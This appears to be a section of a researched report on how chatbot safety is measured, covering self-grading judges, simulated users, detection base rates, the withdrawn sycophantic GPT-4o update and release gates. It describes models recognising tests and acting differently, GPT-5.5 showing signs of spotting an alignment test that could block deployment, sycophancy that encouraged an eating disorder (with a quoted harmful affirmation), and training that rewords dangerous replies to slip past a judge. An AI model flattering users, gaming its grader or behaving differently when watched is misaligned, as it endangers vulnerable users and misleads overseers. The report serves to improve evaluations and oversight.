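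DailySafe's judge, Opus 5.5, was also one of the models being ranked, and it came first. It handled 92.65% of conversations safely and GPT-6 Sol 92.48%, a difference of one conversation in 585. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models judge their own and one another's conversations, the models rated their own an average of 0.9 points safer on the ten-point scale than the other judges did. A much smaller bias could have decided first place in DailySafe. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists self-grading among common faults and suggests using a judge that is not among the models being tested. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested.

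### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

The doctors in SIM-VAIL rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. But they were asked whether they could imagine a real person writing each message, not whether users typically write that way. They also saw one message at a time, so they could not judge whether a simulated user was believable over a whole conversation.

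ImpactBench's internal reviewers read whole conversations. They rated 81% of the simulated users as somewhat or very realistic, but found that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. Most real users probably don't push that hard, so the researchers warn against treating the failure rates as estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

This can affect rankings as well as rates. In an invented example, a chatbot called Elm is unsafe in 1% of ordinary conversations and 60% of those with a very persistent user. Another, Fir, is unsafe in 3% and 30%. A test with only persistent users would rank Fir as much safer. But if one real user in 100 is that persistent, Elm is unsafe in 1.6% of all conversations and Fir in 3.3%. Fir is safer overall only if more than about 6% of users are that persistent, so a developer needs an estimate of that share to know which chatbot is safer.

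Conversations of six or ten turns also can't show harm that takes weeks to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill. SIM-VAIL found that continuing shorter conversations to ten turns raised the average concern score by only 0.23 points, but this is little evidence about a user who returns every night for months. Both studies tested models through their developers' programming interfaces. Consumer products may add memory of past conversations, standing instructions and safety filters, any of which could change the ranking.

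### Chatbots that recognise a test

A chatbot that recognises a simulated user may behave better than it would with a real one. Suppose two chatbots each fail in 20% of real conversations, but one recognises half of the simulated conversations as simulated and behaves perfectly in them. Its measured failure rate will be 10%, while the other's will be 20%. Checking the judge against people would not reveal the problem, because both would correctly mark the replies as safe.

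Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was in an audit. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and newer models may be better at noticing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite reports from AI companies and independent researchers that language models increasingly recognise tests, and say they could not tell how often this happened in ImpactBench. They told the simulated users to behave naturally and searched the transcripts for leaked instructions. They also changed the users' capitalisation and punctuation to look more like casual typing, but this did not clearly change how many failures the test found.

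Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which some models misbehaved even though they knew they were being tested, as if performing. Recognizing a test could therefore make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and neither study measured the size of this effect.

### Why researchers still need simulation

The best reason to use simulated users is that some harms cannot ethically be tested on real people. No responsible researcher would assign patients with psychosis to a chatbot that might confirm their delusions to see how many got worse. Waiting for such harm to occur naturally is troubling and slow. If it happens in one conversation in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that one chatbot causes it twice as often as another would take roughly 235,000 conversations with each.

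Simulation also lets researchers replay a conversation with one reply changed, which is impossible with a real user. In about 500 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, and the improvement was still detectable five turns later.

These are good reasons to use simulation for finding failures and comparing chatbots' responses. But a simulated failure rate still isn't a forecast of real harm, and the scores still need a strong human check. Clinicians can read simulated transcripts without putting any patient at risk, and OpenAI already has clinicians review its models' replies.

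The cost is also modest. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid doctors $65 a session, or about $2,000 for all 488 ratings. At the same pay per exchange, three doctors could read and rate one complete conversation between every user and every chatbot for about $26,000. If they worked blind, their ratings would provide the human ranking the study lacks.

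## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Public use is a harder test because real users bring problems that nobody wrote a prompt or a profile for. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the chatbots, and some from outsiders who open accounts and test the finished products.

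### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version agreed with users too much, a fault known as sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

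OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and choices between two replies. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

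No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written standard for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the standard had an entire section on the subject. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

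The training that made the model sycophantic may also have made the numbers look good, because it partly rewarded the model for pleasing users and the test measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

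The users in the A/B test had more context than any hired rater because they knew their own circumstances. But they reported what they liked, which, as in the DSTC comparison of chatbots, is not the same as what was safe. If 99% of users find a new model slightly more pleasant and the other 1% enjoy dangerous encouragement, approval goes up in both groups.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Its account omits the A/B results and any estimate of how often the withdrawn model encouraged something harmful, so the size of the failure remains unknown.

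### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI published more numbers six months later. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of three problems:

| Possible problem | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

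For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the percentages amounted to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). At the same rates, the groups would now be 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

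OpenAI also measured whether an updated GPT-5 handled these conversations better. It estimated the change in live traffic, ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, and had clinicians compare replies from different models. On the automated tests, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for mental health emergencies, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Converting these scores into reductions in bad replies makes the three methods easier to compare:

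| Problem | Fall in live traffic | Fall in automated tests | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but they differed on where it was largest. The automated tests showed the smallest gain on suicide and self-harm, where the clinicians saw the largest.

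The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. That should have made the clinicians' figures larger, if anything. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A 25% fall followed by a 65% fall makes a total fall of 74%, nearly twice what the clinicians found. The methods used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. The clinicians may also have objected to replies that OpenAI's rules allow. Comparing the automated grader with clinicians on the same replies would help to settle this, but OpenAI's post doesn't include that comparison.

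The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. That would be a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they called half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable.

The automated score measures compliance with a written policy that clinicians helped to review, and should be described that way. The clinicians disagreed too much for a score of 97% to mean that 97% of them would approve. If they differed only through random mistakes, each would misjudge 13% to 18% of replies, and so would approve only 82% to 87% of a set in which every reply was acceptable.

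Since then, OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise signs of harmful intent across separate conversations as well as within one. Clinicians advised on how much of the earlier context is relevant and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. A test that begins every conversation with a blank history can't measure whether the summaries work.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

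OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a rare disease. By its estimate, one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Imagine a detector that catches 95% of those messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would produce these results:

| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
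| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999,900** | **1,000,000** |

The detector classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but fewer than 1% of the messages it flags are harmful. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, it could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

The error-correction formula can in principle recover the true rate, but only if the developer knows the false positive rate extremely precisely. If the detector wrongly flags 1.01% of harmless messages and the developer believes the figure is 1%, a million harmless messages will produce 100 unexpected false alarms. There are only as many real cases, so the corrected estimate will be about twice the true rate.

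A second detector can leave few enough alarms for people to read them all. If it examines the 10,094 flagged messages, catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about 86 real cases and 200 false alarms remain. This only works if the second detector doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Missed cases are much harder to find. Only five of the 989,906 unflagged messages are real cases, so people would have to read an average of nearly 200,000 messages to find each one. A company can therefore measure its detector's false alarms fairly easily but still know little about the cases the detector misses.

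### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a way to look for misuse in live traffic with less computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the user may have requested something harmful, the type of harm, the case's priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. The method needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2%.

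With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another automatic system. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of the conversations that people would call harmful, and self-assessment catches 78% of those and none of the others, then self-assessment catches only 62% of the harmful conversations. The comparison could also understate its accuracy. Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so some of its apparent false positives may be real misuse.

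According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to make these assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests on models of four sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Larger models may judge harm better, or they may only be better at reproducing the stronger model's verdicts, including its mistakes. Comparing their verdicts with human labels is the only way to tell which.

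Every night, the system groups its flags by customer and refers accounts with several serious flags in one day to people on Anthropic's safety team. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This shows that the flags can help uncover real abuse, but not how often people agree with them. Zhang and colleagues' headline results don't include an agreement rate with human reviewers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions human review as an extra check on its automatically graded safety tests, but doesn't say how often reviewers agreed with the grades either.

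Grouping flags by account helps with false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who has 20 harmless conversations in a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. This assumes the errors are independent, but a crime novelist who asks about poisons every day might set off the same false alarm each time.

The number of flags would be a poor safety score for comparing chatbots, because it depends on what users ask for. A chatbot with many criminal users would collect more flags than one with few, even if it refused every harmful request. Counting only the conversations where the chatbot did not refuse would be better, but people would have to check that the chatbot reported its refusals accurately.

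### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of protections and features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

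Three psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. The testers ran these on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
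| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but it had missed almost as many before. The three-point difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in hotlines, which is about 20 prompts.

The averages also don't show large changes in opposite directions on individual topics. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Clinicians judged much of the advice in the new replies to be sound, and some of it better than before.

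The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another.

Testing the finished product revealed problems that a test of the model alone would miss. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. In another conversation, about psychosis, a tester described hearing voices, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies they preferred.

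OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute then checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours or so and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion, but without a breakdown it is hard to know how strong the remaining evidence is. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews.

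OpenAI also said that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. This could be true even if ChatGPT had become worse at recognising a crisis. Suppose 1,000 teenagers' conversations a month warrant a hotline. Before an update, the chatbot displays a hotline in 700 of those conversations and in 300 others. After the update, it displays a hotline in 600 of them and in 900 others. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,500, but missed cases also rise, from 300 to 400. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to publish the share of warranted cases in which a hotline appeared.

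### Outcomes and access

None of these records show what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI counts replies that follow its rules, and the institute counts hotlines and alerts, but neither knows whether anyone called a hotline or was safer as a result. Comparing the health of heavy and light users wouldn't show this either, because people may use a chatbot more when they are already unwell. To find out, researchers would need users' consent, follow-up over months and a fair comparison group.

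The available data are also selected, because companies decide which figures to publish and outside testers choose prompts likely to expose faults. Even a company's complete records depend on what it decided to look for. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have counted every reply that broke its rules on violence or self-harm instructions without learning much about sycophancy.

The companies could run much better comparisons than outsiders can. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose OpenAI randomly assigned a million users to each of two models, and clinicians graded one reply to each of the roughly 1,500 such people in each group without knowing which model wrote it. If 10% of one model's replies were bad and 7% of the other's, one week of data would have a better than 80% chance of revealing the difference.

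The Youth AI Safety Institute wants independent evaluators to have access to products before and after release, data for building better tests, and the results of companies' internal assessments. Sharing the conversations themselves would raise serious privacy concerns, because they are some of the most sensitive that people have. As a compromise, outside clinicians could grade a random sample inside the company's systems, with names removed, and publish their results without needing the company's approval.

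## Using a safety score to decide whether to release a model

A release gate is a rule that a model must satisfy before its developer releases it. The developer sets the rule before seeing the model's score, so that it can't choose a limit to fit the score. Developers can write the rule in several ways, and each makes some kind of mistake more likely.

### Forms of gate and their errors

The simplest release rule is a fixed maximum, such as "unsafe in no more than 1% of test conversations". If the developer only compares the test result with this limit, luck can decide the outcome. In a test of 300 conversations, a model with a true unsafe rate of 2% has a 15% chance of passing, because it may be unsafe in only three or fewer of them. If a developer tests five versions that are all this bad, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes.

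A fixed maximum can also keep a worse model in use. Suppose the current model is unsafe in 4% of conversations and its replacement in 2%. A 1% limit would block the replacement and leave users with a model that fails twice as often.

Requiring the new model to be no worse than the current one avoids this, but the rule is easy to apply wrongly. Some gates might block a new model only if it is statistically significantly worse, when they should require evidence that it is no worse. With 300 test conversations per model, a standard test would detect a rise from 4% to 6% only about 20% of the time, so the worse model would usually pass. A company could make such a gate easier to pass by running fewer test conversations.

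It is safer to require evidence that any increase in the rate of unsafe conversations is smaller than a set margin, such as one percentage point. If both models are unsafe in 4% of conversations, this test needs about 4,750 human-labelled conversations from each model to give the new one an 80% chance of passing. Small increases can still add up over several releases, so the developer should also compare each new model with a fixed older one.

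Both kinds of gate usually rely on an average, which can improve while the most serious harm gets much worse. In this invented example, only 100 of the 10,000 test conversations are about suicide:

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations about suicide (out of 100) | 2 | 30 |
| Unsafe conversations on other subjects (out of 9,900) | 398 | 270 |
| **Overall unsafe rate** | **4%** | **3%** |

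The new model passes any release check based on the overall rate, although it is 15 times as likely to fail a suicidal user. Separate limits for severe harms would catch this. But with 12 limits, each with a 5% chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the errors are independent. Loosening the limits reduces false alarms but lets more real failures through.

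Developers can also use a score only to trigger human review. For instance, a model that scores above 2% might go to a panel of experts, who decide whether to release it. The panel can correct false alarms, but it never sees a dangerous model that scores below the threshold. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew would probably not have been reviewed under such a rule, because none of the release tests measured its main fault. Experts should therefore read a random sample of conversations from every candidate, whatever its score.

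### How many conversations a gate needs

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a chatbot has no failures in 300 conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With one failure, the developer needs about 470 conversations to support the same bound.

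Requiring 300 conversations without a failure would also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. If the gate instead used 2,000 conversations and allowed up to 12 failures, this model would pass almost 80% of the time, and a model at the 1% limit would still pass less than 5% of the time.

Severe harms usually call for lower limits. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no failures for each type of harm. An automatic judge can reduce the number that people have to read. If it catches 80% of unsafe replies and people check only what it flags, the developer needs about 3,750 conversations with no confirmed failure. With a false positive rate of 2%, people would read about 75 of them.

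In its guidance on wellbeing tests, Anthropic suggests, as a rough guide, at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. With one attempt per item, a perfect result on 100 items is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. If one model fails 4% of the time, another must fail about 16% of the time for a 100-item test to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. A test of 100 items can find large faults but is too small for most release decisions between similar models.

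The number of human-labelled conversations needed from each model to tell two unsafe rates apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For models A and B from the earlier worked example, with true rates of 4% and 6%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

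Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 conversations per model.

An automatic judge adds noise. If q is the share of a model's replies that the judge flags and J is the judge's Youden's J on that model, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) / J₁² + q₂(1 − q₂) / J₂²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The judge that ranked A and B in the wrong order flagged 8.96% of A's replies and 6.68% of B's, and its J was 0.74 for A and 0.78 for B. With these figures, the formula gives about 4,900 conversations per model. This assumes that the developer knows the judge's error rates for each model exactly and uses them to correct the scores.

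No person has to read the additional conversations, but measuring the judge's error rates takes many human labels. If the developer believes that the judge wrongly flags 5% of A's safe replies when the true figure is 6%, A's corrected rate is 5.3% instead of 4%, and most of the gap between the models disappears. Measuring that one false positive rate to within a percentage point takes about 2,200 human labels on safe replies, more than the 1,860 labels that would have been enough for A without any judge. Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight needs fewer labels, about 1,060 human-labelled conversations per model when judge verdicts are practically unlimited.

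All these figures hold only if each conversation provides independent evidence. Ten conversations with the same simulated user provide less information than ten with different users. If m conversations share a profile and their results have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten conversations per profile and a correlation of 0.2, a set of 1,860 conversations provides only as much information as about 660 independent ones. AI 800-3, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes statistical models that can account for such grouping. When NIST tried these methods on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks, they in many cases measured the uncertainty of scores more precisely than current methods.

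### What developers say they do

According to Anthropic, safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards should accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should cover. Using scores as evidence in this way is weaker than having a rule that blocks release at a particular score.

Companies publish many of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and the model's behaviour as an agent. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, both described earlier, are more recent. Readers can use such scores to compare models, but they can't tell what score would have stopped a release unless the developer also publishes a limit.

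At OpenAI, a bad score on some safety tests can block a launch. Since the GPT-4o withdrawal, testers' impressions are supposed to count too, so a good score isn't meant to guarantee a release.

The companies' advice on checking graders is more detailed than their published accounts of their own checks. Anthropic tells outside researchers to calibrate automatic graders against expert labels and report the agreement. It also asks them to report results for each severity level and to measure harmful replies and needless refusals separately. A gate with those features would have caught the failure on suicide in the example above. But neither company gave an agreement figure for its own graders described in the previous section.

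OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every report state the claim its test was designed to support. Comparing two models requires using the same tasks and scoring for both, while showing that safeguards resist attack requires testing them against the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount. Evaluators should also check for faults that distort scores, such as refusals, badly designed questions, and test items that appeared in the training data.

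One of OpenAI's examples is especially relevant to release decisions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, tested GPT-5.5 in a setting that indicated high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI's playbook covers capabilities and safeguards, but it sets no pass mark and leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave.

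### Official guidance and legal limits

The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who run automatic tests. It recommends using power analysis to choose the number of test items, and worst-case statistics instead of averages when assessing risk. It also describes automatic tests as useful for screening alongside periodic human review. It doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a chatbot safety score measures. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators get good advice on producing a score but no guidance on where to set the limit for release.

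In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of similar guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wants organisations to adopt the practices voluntarily.

According to a footnote in the international document, Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements concern the quality of the evidence, so an evaluation could meet all of them and still show that a chatbot is dangerous.

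China has official numerical limits. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets these thresholds for generative AI services:

| Test | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies free of 31 listed risks, according to people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
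| Replies free of the same risks, according to keywords or classifiers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

The standard is not itself a law, and a catalogue entry for it, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes it as "recommended". But its introduction says it supports the filing and registration of AI services, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* says an earlier draft of the requirements supported binding regulations from 2023. Tech Jack Solutions describes the thresholds as pass marks for the regulator's filing assessment. If so, they are close to a legal limit in practice. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging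 Technology, doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

The Chinese standard sensibly limits needless refusals as well as harmful replies, requires both human and automatic checks, and calls for a new assessment after important updates. But its definition of risk includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, so part of the score measures compliance with political censorship.

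The 90% threshold also applies to an average, which can hide a severe failure. The bank of test questions must contain at least 2,000, but as few as 20 need to concern danger to someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 from such a bank would include about 10 of them. A service could give a dangerous reply to all 10 and lose only one percentage point.

### What happens when developers train against the score

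A score is most informative before anyone tries to improve it. Developers often "hillclimb", meaning they change a system, rerun the test and keep the changes that raise the score. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, warns that this is hard to do "without fooling yourself".

Chance is one reason. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 300 conversations each, and every version is truly unsafe in 4% of conversations. If the results vary independently, the best version will on average score about 2%. The developer will seem to have halved the failure rate without making the model any safer, and a fresh test of that version would probably give a result near 4%.

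Training can also teach a model to avoid detection. In the next example, a model starts with 600 unsafe replies in 10,000, and the judge catches 480 of them. Training then reduces the number that the judge catches to 100. The effect on users depends on whether the other 380 replies became safe or merely changed their wording, for instance by opening with an apology before giving the same dangerous answer:

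| | Before training | After training, if all 380 became safe | After training, if 180 became safe and 200 were reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and caught | 480 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe and missed | 120 | 120 | 320 |
| **Total unsafe** | **600** | **220** | **420** |
| Judge's detection rate | 80% | 45% | 24% |

The number of unsafe replies the judge catches falls by 79% in both cases, but the true number falls by 63% in one and only 30% in the other. Even genuine improvement lowers the judge's detection rate, because training removes only failures the judge can detect. Correcting the new score with the old detection rate would give an estimate of 125 unsafe replies, far below either true figure.

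Hidden test sets prevent a model from learning the questions. The International Network advises evaluators to divide their items into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the test setup, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. A developer could use the same division when training a model. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. NIST has a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, but it will begin with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

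A hidden test set becomes less reliable each time developers see a result and change the model in response, because they fit the model a little more closely to those questions. A gate should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new questions after a failure. The Chinese standard requires providers to update their question banks at least once a month. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The second score will be inflated if the questions are the same both times.

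Testing with new questions doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. A developer who uses one judge to reward the model in training should use a different one for the release test, preferably from another company. This only helps with mistakes that the judges don't share, and many judges overrate responses that contain apologies.

People therefore also need to label replies from each candidate, including some that the judge passed. In the example, these labels would show that the detection rate had fallen to 45% or 24%. Small updates need new labels too, especially if they were trained to improve the score, because that training can make the old error rates wrong.

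### Binding rules and expert judgement

A binding gate protects the release decision from launch pressure. By the time the results arrive, the company may have announced a date, and a rival may have released a better model. Staff who want to go ahead can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad score. A published numerical rule makes this harder, because outsiders can check whether the company followed it.

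Without such a rule, the public has to trust the company. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* illustrates the problem, although it covers catastrophic risks rather than ordinary chatbot failures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and that nothing in it seems likely to bind the company in an important way.

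The argument for expert judgement is that a rule can only use what someone has decided to measure. Experts can notice a new kind of failure, or see that a score rose because the judge misread a harmless change in style. They can also ask what the researchers measured and which claims it supports, as *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends for any experiment. A low score on single prompts, for example, doesn't support a claim about long conversations with teenagers.

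Experts still need scores to decide which transcripts to read. If a model fails severely in one conversation in 1,000, an expert who reads 100 random transcripts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Experts also disagree about what is harmful, as OpenAI's clinicians often did, so the outcome may depend on who is on the panel.

The reviewers' independence also matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation nonprofit METR, assessed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on dangerous behaviour by models in high-stakes settings. They disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. Anthropic made no redactions, but a company with that power could suppress an unfavourable verdict.

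Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even with such access, evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

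The assumptions behind a release decision should be public, whether a rule or a panel makes the decision. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind evaluations used in regulation should be stated and justified, including the assumption that a test is a good substitute for the danger it represents. For a chatbot safety score, the developer would have to explain why the test conversations resemble real use and why the judge's error rates still hold for the new model.

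A gate that works in one direction seems better than either a purely numerical rule or a free decision by experts. The model would have to meet the numerical limits, and experts could still block it if it did, but they could not approve a model that had failed. One version of the rule for an update might be:

1. The 95% upper bound on the increase in the overall unsafe rate, compared with the current model, is below one percentage point.
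2. For each severe harm, people confirm no failures in 3,750 conversations that a judge has screened.
3. The model refuses no more than 5% of harmless requests.
4. Experts who don't depend on the company for their income read a random sample of conversations, and none of them finds a serious new fault.

The exact numbers are value judgements, and a children's app would need stricter ones than a coding assistant. If the developer believes that a faulty judge caused a failure, people can label a new random sample, and the gate can use their labels instead. The developer should write that procedure into the rule before testing begins. The rule also needs an exception for a replacement that is clearly safer than the current model, both overall and for each severe harm. Without this exception, the second condition could block a replacement that fails suicidal users far less often than the current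 model does.
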